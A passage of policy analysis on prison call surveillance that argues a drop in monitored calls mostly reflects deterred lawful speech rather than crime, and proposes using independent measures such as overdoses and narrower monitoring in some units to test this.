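The base rate of calls about crime limits how much of the fall in calls could be deterred crime. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million prison calls discussed a crime. If monitoring cuts the total by 5%, 50,000 calls disappear. Even if these include all 1,000 calls about crime, the other 49,000 (98%) would have been lawful. The monitoring may still be worthwhile, because one of the 1,000 might have arranged a murder, but the sheriff can't count every missing call as a prevented crime.

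The subjects people avoid also help show whether surveillance deters crime or lawful speech. In the UAW survey, 416 people said they had changed their online activity involving criticism of the Trump administration or its policies. The First Amendment protects such criticism, so nobody can justify its loss as crime prevention. A fall in coded talk about drug deliveries on prison calls would be much better evidence that surveillance deterred crime, though smugglers may only have switched to illegal mobile phones. To check, a prison needs a measure independent of the calls, such as overdoses or assaults that needed hospital treatment. If calls to family fall while overdoses stay the same, the software has probably deterred more speech than crime.

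A prison can also test whether narrower monitoring would deter the same crimes with less harm. In some housing units, it could limit the software to detecting drug smuggling and threats against witnesses, and tell prisoners and their families exactly what it looks for. It would keep the broader system elsewhere. If family calls recover in the units with narrower monitoring and violence and overdoses don't rise there, the broader monitoring was suppressing lawful contact without measurably improving safety.
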